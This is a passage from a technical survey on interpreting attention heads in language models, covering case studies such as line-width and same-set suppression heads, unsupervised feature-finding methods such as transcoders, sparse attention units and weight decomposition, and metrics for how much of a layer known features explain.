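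Kamath and colleagues had earlier found that a model can rely on loose matching even when it repeats a word exactly. In their prompt, the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally, and the next sentence ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copied the name attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally", in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". These heads would be counted as ordinary induction heads under a token-based score, because the text contains an exact repeat.

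The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues has a similar weakness because it rewards heads for attending to the exact token the model is copying. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses questions that a model can answer only by understanding the relevant passage. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and push the model towards the answer "Yuki". The paper scores each head by how much its output raises the logit of the right answer, comparing the relevant passage with the rest of the context.

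In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads on this score reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the top 50 on the literal score reduced it only to 0.292. When Gema and colleagues recalculated the literal score on their own questions, disabling its top 50 heads left the overlap at 0.337, so changing the texts alone did not close the gap between the two scores.

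Their own score has limits too. A version that used only attention, with the same comparison between passage and context, reduced the quality to 0.148, which means much of the improvement came from the comparison and not from reading the OV circuit. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did more damage than the full score. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten heads by activation patching were also in the top ten on the new score. The score seems better at finding a group of heads that together matter for retrieval than at picking out individual heads.

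### The line-width head

The line-width head comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025), a study of how Claude Haiku 3.5 breaks lines in fixed-width text. In its prompts, the model had to decide whether a word such as "aluminum" would fit on the current line. To do this, it has to estimate how long earlier lines were, and this head helps by attending from one newline to the previous one.

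On ordinary text, the same head also joins the two parts of split words and years. To compare these three behaviours with the clusters in the PCA plots, Luger and colleagues sorted the token pairs by simple rules, such as a "1" followed by a three-digit number. The rules matched the clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they read.

QK attribution then gave a plausible but incomplete account of the years. It paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. This obvious rule is wrong for the last 13 years because there is a cut-off at 1986, which the attribution didn't reveal and the team doesn't explain. An attribution only explains a score that has already occurred, so it doesn't provide a rule for untried inputs.

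They also have not determined whether the head performs these behaviours alone or shares them with other heads. As a stricter test, they propose finding weights for three new heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original head's output.

Gurnee and colleagues had already found that what heads do outside a task can affect the task itself. They examined the heads involved in counting characters on a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attended from a newline to the previous newline attended instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section in git diffs (lists of code changes). The line count may need to restart there. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, which contained no code, the heads divided their attention between the newline and the "@@", and the model became much less likely to break the line where it should.

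To check that this was not just a reaction to odd characters, the team tried 180 two-character strings. Most reduced the probability of a newline only moderately, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. The few strings that had a large effect mostly looked like code or separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the earlier newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. A researcher who knew only the line-breaking role would have had no reason to expect this error.

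### Is answer selection one behaviour?

Kamath and colleagues traced the answer-selection head on a question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. A query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question matched a key feature for "correct answer", and the OV circuit copied the letter B. In support of this account, when they weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. The query bias also favoured correct answers, which suggested that the head might attend to them even without a multiple-choice question.

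None of the head's top examples on ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues were not surprised, because such questions are rare and the model is unlikely to use a whole head only for them. But the first steps of their workflow revealed little about what the head did on ordinary text. The attention patterns were vague, which the team says is typical of middle layers, and the PCA plots showed one continuous cloud.

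QK attribution was more useful, because it revealed the common pattern of attending to relevant content. But the features involved differed between multiple-choice questions, dialogue and sentiment classification, so the team needed a way to tell whether the head treated them as alike. They projected each feature's direction through the head's key weights and looked at which directions came out close together, using the cosine similarity

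$$\cos\left(W_K v_a,\; W_K v_c\right)$$

This measure is 1 if two features point in the same direction after the projection and 0 if they are at right angles. The features closest to the "correct answer" feature were other markers of relevant content. They were almost at right angles to it in the residual stream, so the head's weights had aligned them. The same happened on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

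This is fairly good evidence that the head's behavior on multiple-choice questions is one instance of something broader. The evidence that the head does only one thing is weaker, because the team examined only a handful of examples and say they lack a description precise enough to test. "Attends to relevant content" is hard to contradict, since almost any attended token can be called relevant in some sense.

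Kamath and colleagues found attention heads that respond to whether a colour fits an object and also to whether a sum is correct. When they asked the model whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads, which they called concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" when the two agreed. Another set, the discordance heads, attended when the colour was wrong. The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. When the team replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no. The head weights supported this interpretation without any dictionary, since the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. This evidence covers only two kinds of question, and the team says it does not know how many other properties these heads can check.

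### The city that does not belong

The same-set suppression head had no previous name. Its top tokens were mostly places, along with some people and teams. In one passage, it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This counted against the natural guess from its top tokens, that the head linked things that belong together.

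The team tested the opposite idea by writing their own sentences. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. These trials led to the 185 generated sentences, each of which names five cities, one of them foreign. The foreign city received the most attention in 98 per cent of them, whereas we would expect 20 per cent if the head ignored which country each city belonged to.

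The head's weights help to explain this result. The team calculated a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, and subtracted the average from each set. They then compared the directions:

| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

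A country and its own cities start out slightly similar, and the head's query and key weights turn this into a strong mismatch. The foreign city gets little or no boost of its own. It receives the most attention because the head lowers the scores of the others. Suppose four domestic cities each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0. If we ignore the other words in the sentence, the softmax gives the foreign city

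$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + 4e^{-2}} \approx 0.65$$

and each of the others about 0.09.

Ordinary text was harder to explain. In one passage, the same-set head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated remark. QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" paired with a Zambian feature at "a", though "a" has nothing to do with Zambia. The team looked for heads that attended from this "a" to earlier words and found one that attended to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. That head had written Zambian features at "a", and the same-set head was reading them. Ivory Coast did not fit the passage, which was about a trip to Zambia.

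To test this explanation, the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and to 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. A country that matches the Zambian features therefore receives much less attention than most that don't, as the hypothesis predicts. But 0.27 is still far below 0.87, so a mismatch with Zambia can explain only part of the original attention. Something else about Ivory Coast, or about how its name splits into tokens, may also matter.

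The team also found examples that do not fit the description. Some had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from one region, so none was the odd one out. The test sentences isolate a real mechanism, but it would be wrong to count this head as "explained".

### Unsuspected roles in other models

Evidence from other models also suggests that a head's first known role may not be its only one. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould and colleagues named successor heads, which map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They then examined the texts in which one such head, L12H0, most improved the next prediction. In some, it promoted the successor of an earlier word, as expected, but in others it promoted an acronym of earlier words or copied a word. This method doesn't require a guess about the second role, but it favours roles that greatly improve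 a few predictions over those that slightly improve many. Kissane and colleagues later confirmed two unrelated roles for head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small.

Changing the test sentences can also show that the first description was wrong. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model interpret an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They studied two Pythia models from 2023, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. In the smaller model, head 2 in layer 3 looked like a good candidate. Its attention from the noun to the adjective averaged 0.76 and grew during training at about the same time as the model got better at separating the meanings.

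The adjective always came directly before the noun, however, so a head that simply attended to the previous token would have looked much the same. Rivière and Trott ran three further tests:

- **Previous tokens in general.** They compared the head's attention to the adjective with its attention to the preceding token elsewhere. It attended more to the adjective, which favoured the original interpretation.
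- **A different position.** They put extra words between adjective and noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head now attended mostly to "of". Another head in the same layer, head 1, still attended to the adjective.
- **A different part of speech.** They used sentences in which a verb or another noun settles the meaning, such as "He swung the bat". Almost entirely different heads attended to the clue.

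The first test alone would have supported the wrong conclusion. The candidate heads in the smaller model may help with ambiguous nouns, but their behavior depends heavily on the form of the sentence. Several heads in the larger model attended to the clue in all these settings, so "disambiguation head" is a more reasonable name for them.

But the heads with the most general behaviour did not have the greatest effect. Disabling the candidate heads reduced performance about 30 times as much in the smaller model as in the larger one. In the larger model, the effect was tiny on average and absent in the layer that performed best. Other heads may perform the same function, since the larger model has 16 times as many. The researchers measured these effects only on the original type of sentence and did not check whether the heads attend to the adjective equally strongly when the noun is unambiguous,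 as in "marinated pork". If so, the heads may link nouns to their modifiers in general.

### Selection and competition

Luger and colleagues did not choose their heads at random, so the four cases cannot show how often a narrow task is misleading about what a head does. The team chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly. It was also in an early layer, where attention patterns are easier to read. They found it without much searching and expect there are more like it, but a random sample would probably contain a larger share of heads that are hard to describe simply, as the same-set head was.

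Looking at one pair of tokens at a time also hides the competition between pairs. In the sentences about cities, an attribution for the country and the foreign city alone would explain little of the high attention between them. Explaining it also requires examining the pairs that received less attention. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative contributions to those pairs, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter, so a person has to search for them.

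In June 2026, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so users can now inspect far more heads. Users can rank heads by precomputed measures, such as the induction score, which the announcement uses as its example. Someone who starts with that ranking will find literal induction heads first and may miss induction heads that match rhymes. Users can also open a head that does not stand out on any measure, but they still have to work out what it does.

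## Which search methods depend less on expectations?

Some methods produce candidate attention features without a target task, score or named behaviour. Most of them train a substitute for part of an attention layer and treat its components as the features. Others split the model's weights into parts or sort its attention patterns. None of these methods requires researchers to know in advance that induction exists. But each restricts features to a particular form, such as a single output direction, and will distort or miss a behaviour that has a different form.

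### Features that borrow the heads' attention patterns

In preliminary work in 2025, Jermyn and colleagues first tried the most ambitious version of this idea. They built an attention layer with many more heads than the original and trained it to give the same output, with a penalty that favoured simple heads. Some of the new heads implemented single skip-trigrams and others seemed to do induction. But the results were messy, and the team could not get the training to work well.

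They then stopped trying to learn new attention patterns and let features reuse the existing ones. The result is a multi-token transcoder, which works like this:

1. At each token $j$, an encoder like that of an SAE computes a strength $f_k(x_j)$ for every feature $k$.
2. Each feature has a learned set of weights, its head loadings $\ell_{k,h}$, which mix the attention patterns $A^h$ of the original heads into one pattern for that feature.
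3. The feature's strength moves along this pattern to other tokens, where a decoder writes it in a fixed direction $d_k$.

Leaving out constants, the output at token $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \ell_{k,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big) f_k(x_j)$$

One of the heads in the inner sum is a dummy that attends only to the current token, so a feature can also represent processing that doesn't move information between tokens.

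The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features were for induction and relied mainly on known induction heads. Among the less familiar features, one attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s, and another followed negative sentiment and changed sign where the text reversed it. Many features attended to the current token and subtracted the previous one. An ordinary head cannot do this, because its attention weights are never negative, but a mixture of heads can. The team did not know what these features were for and tentatively compared them to edge detectors. A search that started from known behaviours would probably not have found them, but they could be a side effect of allowing negative loadings.

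In the earlier comparison, transcoders that tied each feature to one head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A head-by-head search may therefore return more features than necessary, and they may be harder to interpret.

Another comparison tested whether a method can learn what an attention feature moves separately from where it moves it. The team trained an SAE alongside a second decoder, which sent each of the SAE's features through a single head but did not influence which features the SAE learned. Many of these features attended broadly or did several unrelated things. They reconstructed the layer slightly better than an ordinary single-head transcoder when very few could be active, and about as well or much worse otherwise. The team concluded that what a feature moves and where it moves it are probably linked, and that a method should learn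 them together. SAEs trained only on attention outputs, like those in the survey of GPT-2 Small, do not learn them together.

Multi-token transcoders take the original attention patterns as given, so they can show that a feature moves information from the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but not why the model attended to that option.

### Features shared between layers

A transcoder for one layer also cannot show whether the model spreads a feature over several layers. To study this, the team trained SAEs on value vectors, which contain the information that heads can move from a token. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these had the clearest induction heads, then trained one SAE on each layer and one on both together. At the same error, the joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

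Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. But the two layers' value vectors may share features simply because their inputs are similar, since both layers read from the same residual stream and each layer only adds to it. In either case, a researcher who adds up the features in separate dictionaries for each layer will count some more than once. Value SAEs also receive no queries or keys, so they give no information about why a head attends where it does.

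### Thousands of narrow heads

He and colleagues call their layer of thousands of small heads Low-Rank Sparse Attention. It learns new attention patterns as well as new outputs. Unit $h$, one of these small heads, reads one number from each token, adds these numbers up according to its attention pattern, and writes the total in one direction:

$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z^h_i\, w^h_o$$

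Only the $K$ units with the largest totals contribute at each token. In Pythia-160M, 64 of about 6,000 units per layer are active at a time, and in Llama-3.1-8B, 128 of about 32,000 are.

To limit the number of parameters, units share QK circuits in groups of 64 or 128. A layer of Pythia-160M therefore has only 96 separate rules for where to attend, compared with 12 in the original. The shared rules do more than copy the original ones, since the share of variance left unexplained rose from 11.3 to 12.4 per cent when the team fixed them to the original QK weights.

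The clearest new findings came from Llama-3.1-8B. Given "36+62=", the model uses three units to fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Another three units identify 62 in a similar way. Some of these units respond to different numbers depending on the operation. One responds to second numbers ending in 2 when the model is adding, but only to the number 2 itself when it is dividing. No single unit represents "36", and someone who searched for a head that copies numbers might have missed how several units identify it together.

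Other units track a topic. One attends from every later token in a sentence back to words about the presidency. The team found similar units for alcohol addiction, medication instructions and terms of service, and suggests that they steer predictions towards suitable vocabulary. The team came across these topic units while browsing, but found the arithmetic units by prompting with sums and measuring which units affected the answer. It used the same approach to find units that matched published heads. Much of the search through the training results therefore relied on named targets, although the training itself did not.

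The paper reports in its main text that about 25 per cent of units draw on several original heads. An appendix counts how many original heads are needed to account for 90 per cent of each unit in Pythia-160M. About half of the units need more than one head. A quarter need two, an eighth need three and an eighth need more. The main-text figure may therefore understate how many units draw on several heads.

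Most of the units never become active, so the size of the substitute is a poor guide to how many features a layer has. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes some of this inactivity to random starting weights, which are not matched to the small part of the available space that attention outputs occupy. Starting the units inside that part left far fewer of them inactive and improved the reconstruction. The number of units a search finds can therefore change with the starting weights, even when the model under study stays the same.

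### Why did induction features do nearly all the work?

QK diagonalisation addresses the question that transcoders leave open, of why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues passed a head's query vectors through one encoder and its key vectors through another. They then paired the features off, so that query feature 1 interacts only with key feature 1, query feature 2 only with key feature 2, and so on. The reconstructed score is

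$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_{f} a_f(q_i)\, b_f(k_j)$$

where $a_f$ and $b_f$ are the strengths of the two halves of feature $f$. A softmax turns these scores into an attention pattern, and training makes this pattern as close as possible to the head's own while using few features. With $n$ features there are only $n$ pairs to examine. QK attribution, by comparison, allows any feature at one token to pair with any feature at the other.

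In almost every version, around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, however many others the team allowed. When the team decomposed a single head, the other features were usually inactive or active too rarely to matter. When they decomposed all the heads in a layer together, the other features were active but cancelled out, because half raised attention scores and half lowered them.

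These heads may do little besides induction, in which case searches keep finding induction features because the model relies on them. But then a thousand induction features should have reproduced the attention patterns well, and they did not. The team wanted a normalised error below about 0.25 with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions, and struggled to reach it. The unexplained part of the patterns might be a more complicated form of induction or something else.

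The team suspects that the features are too simple. Each half of a feature is a single direction, so a feature can match, for example, "the current token is a surname" with "the previous token was a surname". A rule that compares two tokens along many dimensions at once needs many such features. These features can still represent induction fairly well because it divides naturally into cases, one for each token or group of tokens. The features the team found included induction on surnames, on words for directions, and on syllables in words that start with C or K.

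He et al. have evidence for the same conclusion. When they made their units' QK circuits narrower than the 64 dimensions of the original heads, keeping the total number of parameters fixed, reconstruction became much worse. They suggest that some attention units may need several dimensions to compute where to attend, and give induction as a possible example.

A third possibility is faulty training. The cancelling features in the multi-head version may be a sign of this, because activating them incurred a penalty without any benefit. Successful training should have switched them off. Jermyn and colleagues could not rule out faulty training, but they thought the form of the features was the more likely cause and began work on features with several dimensions on each side.

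*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a small project with a looser method, offers some help in choosing between these readings. It trained separate SAEs on the queries and keys of individual heads, without pairing the features. In a two-layer model, it found many features in a previous-token head, which does not do induction. Nearly every feature stood for one position in the text, so the query feature for position 40 matched the key feature for position 39. A reader would see "attend to the previous token" as one rule, but the SAEs needed more than a hundred features to represent it. In GPT-2 Small, the position features were blurred over 10 to 20 positions.

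The same project also applied the method to name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 Small. It found a key-side feature for first names and a query-side feature for names having appeared earlier. But this pair was also the strongest match between the final token and "John", so it could not explain why the head prefers "Mary". The SAEs had no features for two other behaviours the author expected from this head: recalling a surname after "Mr" and turning names into Twitter handles. This was a brief attempt with only 256 features, so the failure is weak evidence about the method. It does show that an SAE can roughly reproduce a head's attention pattern and still lack features for things the head is thought to do.

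These results mean that the thousand induction features are not a safe estimate of how much of attention is induction, because the search was for features of a form that suits induction. A useful test would be to run QK diagonalisation on a head with a different, well-tested behaviour, such as same-set suppression. If the method found nothing there either, the failure would clearly be due to the method.

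### One behaviour, many features

A transcoder feature or a Low-Rank Sparse Attention unit can write in only one direction. Suppose a head copies any of the seven days of the week, and the model represents the days as seven independent directions. Reproducing the head then takes at least seven units. Sparsity also encourages having one unit per day, because then only one unit has to be active at a time. A researcher would see seven features, although the head follows one rule.

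Three of the published units for layer 6 of Pythia-160M have the same automatic label, "Abbreviations in parentheses". They may be fragments of one behaviour, or they may do different things that the label is too coarse to distinguish. We can't tell which from the labels alone.

Grouping features that use the same attention pattern might put the fragments back together. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their transcoder features by head loadings. Many induction features had almost identical loadings, and other groups also made sense, including one for a token's place in its sentence and one that probably predicts delimiters. The team expected many small groups for skip-trigrams, which each carry one kind of information, and a few large groups for induction and copying, which carry many kinds.

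They used k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups, and varied that number over several orders of magnitude. The smooth power law mentioned earlier appeared every time. Because a feature spread over two layers might have blurred the result, they repeated the analysis with a two-layer value SAE and got much the same curve.

A gap would have suggested where to stop dividing, but without one, the number of families depends on how many groups are requested. A power law also has a long tail. In an invented example of 1,000 families, the second is half as large as the first, the third is a third as large as the first, and so on. The ten largest families contain 39 per cent of all the features, the next 90 contain 30 per cent, and the remaining 900 contain 31 per cent. A search could find the ten largest quickly and then spend years on the tail, with each discovery adding less than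 the one before.

The result doesn't prove that families are arbitrary. K-means returns the requested number of groups whether or not real groups exist, and head loadings capture only one kind of similarity. The three behaviours of the line-width head have little in common, but their loadings would be similar if that head contributed most to each. When He and colleagues grouped units by shared QK circuit, the units in some groups likewise had no clear connection in meaning. Jermyn and colleagues conclude only that attention features do not seem to form separate families by how many dimensions of information they move. The features could still form families by function.

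### Searching the weights

Weights stay the same whatever text a researcher picks, so a search that starts from them avoids one source of bias. The simplest version follows a token through a head's OV circuit. MAPS, Elhelo and Geva's 2024 method for describing heads from their parameters, uses the matrix

$$M = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors back into scores for tokens. Each entry shows how strongly attending to one token promotes another, and the largest entries suggest what the head does. This works for mappings between single tokens, such as countries and capitals. It leaves out the QK circuit, and it cannot show what a head does with information that earlier layers have built up and that does not correspond to any token.

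For the QK circuit, researchers can use singular vectors, which split a head's weights into pairs of directions ordered by strength:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_i \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

A head's singular vectors can be found without training, but they have to be at right angles to each other, and there can be no more of them than the head has dimensions. If a model packs more features than that into a head, the singular vectors cannot all match features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives some reason to think they often do. In its toy model, a head's attention was concentrated in a few singular directions only when the tokens contained a feature the head was supposed to detect. In Pythia, attention on a test prompt generally became concentrated in fewer directions during training.

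Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) turned this into a search in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. For a head that attends from one token to another, they break the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and project each output onto each singular direction. They then remove the combinations that contribute most, one at a time, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed combinations are the "signals" that caused the head to attend there. The search continues backwards from each signal to the component that wrote it. Unlike patching, this method needs only one run of the model and no second sentence for comparison, so it can't miss something because of how that sentence was chosen.

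On 100 prompts for indirect object identification, the method produced between 13,000 and 22,000 signals per model. A language model described each signal, and a judge checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest contexts better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of signals counted as interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The test is lenient, because a description only has to do reliably better than chance. The signals also varied with the prompt, which a single fixed circuit would hide. GPT-2 Small used different signals depending on the order of the two names, while Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording.

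Most signals used just one singular direction. This doesn't rule out the idea that attention needs features with many dimensions, because Franco and colleagues explain one pair of tokens at a time and stop once they have removed enough to break the attention. A head can depend on one direction for each pair and still need dozens to account for its behaviour on all text. The search starts from an answer to a known task, so researchers don't have to guess what heads do, but they will miss heads that the task doesn't use.

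#### Breaking weights into removable pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues use training, rather than a direct calculation, to split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. They also train a second network to predict which pieces matter at each token. During training, an adversary removes pieces predicted not to matter, in whatever combination changes the model's output most, and training penalizes that change. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) tried an earlier version of the method on a toy model of induction.

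The method requires that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, which is meant to prevent splitting, where one mechanism is divided into many narrow pieces. If the method split a mechanism this way and called only one piece important at a time, the adversary could leave the others switched on, and together they would spoil the output. Consistent with this argument, when the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they trained on the model's MLP layers for comparison, the number in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

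A search for completeness needs a stable count, and none of the dictionary methods above has produced one. In the attention layer that the team studied most closely, 15 pieces of the query matrix and 48 pieces of the key matrix were in use. These form at most 720 pairs, few enough for a person to inspect them all.

The team described three behaviours in that layer. In the first, a query piece and a key piece that are both important at nearly every token make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in all of those heads. In the second, the same query piece pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Different heads use this pair at different distances, with one attending many tokens back. The third is the detector for "it is" and "there is". Attention to the previous token is already familiar, and the team looked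 for it by starting with the largest pieces. They noticed the attention to punctuation without first writing a score for it, because its pair of pieces stood out in a plot of interactions.

However, the stable count comes from a four-layer model and includes only pieces that become active at least once in a million tokens. Removing some combinations of pieces also harms the model's predictions. When the adversary had 20 steps to find a harmful combination, it changed the predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.8), but with 160 steps it changed them drastically (a divergence of 25). The team argues that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable.

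Larger models may be harder. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix can be divided in many ways and that the weights alone don't show which is right. Their method ties each piece to one feature of the model's activations, so that the piece switches on exactly when the feature is present. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, including an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. A judge saw examples for a piece along with one intruder and had to pick out the intruder. On a matrix from an MLP layer in Gemma-2-2B, the judge succeeded 62 per cent of the time for their pieces and 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, for pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Cao and colleagues ran this comparison of their own method with a rival themselves. They report a clear advantage on the attention matrix too.

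This improvement depends on another assumption. If a piece of the weights responds to a combination of features, the method has to assign it to one of them or split it. Cao and colleagues also checked their method on the indirect-object circuit, where it recovered pieces for induction, duplicate tokens, S-inhibition and name moving. Like other checks against known heads, this one provides little evidence about what the method misses.

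Some recent methods for studying attention still require researchers to choose features in advance, or they change the model. Lee and colleagues can find subspaces shared by a head's queries and keys only if they know beforehand which features to compare, and they leave an unsupervised version to future work. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further until few connections between tokens remain, then explains each remaining connection by the features at either end. In one example, a few heads carry information about "large" to a later token and turn it into "small" when the text requires the opposite. Inspecting every connection is more realistic when there are fewer, but the results describe the altered model, which may not work the same way as the original.

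### Sorting attention patterns by shape

Katzy and colleagues look only at the shape of attention patterns, not at weights or features. The network they trained to fill in half-hidden patterns also summarises each pattern as 512 numbers. They reduced these to eight numbers and grouped similar patterns separately for each head, using about 110,000 patterns per head. The largest of the three StarCoder2 models required 1,920 groupings, one for each head.

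Some groups looked familiar, with diagonal lines like those of induction heads or vertical stripes where many tokens attend to one. Others had square blocks with bright diagonals, which the team had not seen described. The blocks varied in size between heads and did not appear when the team fed the models random tokens, so they probably reflect something about the structure of code, but their function is unknown.

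Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model had only a few groups. The 7-billion-parameter model had many heads with a wide variety of groups, especially in later layers, and the 15-billion-parameter model had fewer such heads. Adding up the groups across heads doesn't give a count of behaviours, because a group in one head has no fixed counterpart in another. The method also put two versions of the square pattern in different groups, although the team regarded them as the same motif at different scales.

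The groups carry information about what the model is doing. A classifier used the group that each head's pattern fell into to judge whether the model's next prediction was right. It was correct 55 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task, where guessing would give about 50. Switching off a few of the heads that the classifier relied on most fixed more predictions than it broke, with a net gain of up to 271 in 2,000 when the task was to predict the end of a line. Switching off several hundred heads made every prediction wrong. However, the shape of the patterns does not reveal what information moves along them.

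### What takes the place of the researcher's guess?

Each method relies on a guess about the form of features rather than about behaviour. The last column below gives a case that each method would probably miss or distort.

| Method | What it assumes a feature is | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoder | A mixture of existing attention patterns with one output direction | Why the answer-selection head picks the right option |
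| Value SAE | A direction in the information that heads can move | Same-set suppression, which depends on where a head attends |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | A small head with one output direction | Copying names in general, which becomes many units |
| QK diagonalisation with single directions | One query direction paired with one key direction | Induction on rhyme, which may need a feature for each sound |
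| Singular vectors | One of a limited set of directions at right angles | A head with more features than dimensions |
| Learned pieces of weights | A simple piece that the model can do without when it is unimportant | Behaviour that occurs less than once in a million tokens |
| Pattern autoencoder | A recognisable shape | The difference between name movers and negative name movers, which attend to the same names |

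These blind spots differ, so one method may reveal a behaviour that another distorts. However, the trained substitutes all favour explanations in which few features are active at once. If part of an attention layer's work consists of many small contributions at every token, they would all tend to leave it out or replace it with something simpler.

Researchers' expectations also affect which results they choose to read. He et al. trained thousands of units for each layer of Pythia-160M without specifying any behaviour in advance, but the unit they explained in most detail for that model performs induction, an already published behaviour, on the word "you". They presented four more units to show that the method rediscovers published types: an acronym head, a successor head, a copy-suppression head and an attention sink (a head that attends mostly to the first token).

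## How much of an attention layer do the known features explain?

Researchers can measure how much a set of features leaves out without knowing what the missing part does. They replace an attention layer's output with the version rebuilt from the features and see how much the model's predictions change. By this test, the attention dictionaries of Kissane and colleagues look fairly complete. But the scores depend heavily on the baseline and average over so much text that a rare behaviour hardly affects them.

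### Reconstruction error and loss recovered

The simplest measure is the size of the unexplained remainder, $x - \hat{x}$. If $\bar{x}$ is the layer's average output, the fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. This measure gives the same weight to every direction in the output, although the model's predictions may depend heavily on a small component and hardly at all on a large one.

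The loss-recovered score measures the effect on predictions instead. Kissane and colleagues compare the model's average loss in three conditions: intact ($L$), with the reconstruction in place of the layer's output ($L_{\text{SAE}}$), and with that output set to zero ($L_0$). The score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

In an invented example, the loss is 3.0 with the layer intact, 3.5 with it removed and 3.1 with the reconstruction in its place. Removing the layer raises the loss by 0.5 and using the reconstruction raises it by 0.1, so the dictionary recovers 80 per cent of the layer's effect on the loss.

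Now suppose the dictionary also loses a behaviour that matters on one token in a thousand, and that this raises the loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats, the usual unit of loss. The model then gives the right token about a seventh of its former probability. The average loss rises by only 0.002 nats, and the score falls from 80 to 79.6 per cent. A researcher would probably take such a small change for noise, even if the behaviour was the one that mattered most for safety.

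Setting the output to zero is also a lenient baseline. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Zeroing removes this constant as well as the information that varies from token to token, so it can raise the loss more than removing that information alone would. This increases the denominator, which makes any reconstruction look better. Suppose that in the example, replacing the layer's output with its average gives a loss of 3.2. A dictionary with no features, which outputs this average at every token, would recover 60 per cent. With the average as the baseline, it would score zero, and the real dictionary would score 50 per cent instead of 80.

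Features that nobody understands also count toward the score. In the one layer of Gemma-2B that Kissane and colleagues tested, the dictionary recovered 75 per cent of the loss, but they could interpret only about two-thirds of the 30 features they sampled.

### How much of one head does copy suppression explain?

A stricter test keeps only the part of a component that researchers claim to understand. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) applied this test to head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, which reduces the model's tendency to repeat earlier words. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head makes the model less likely to predict "love" again.

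The team removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output in two steps:

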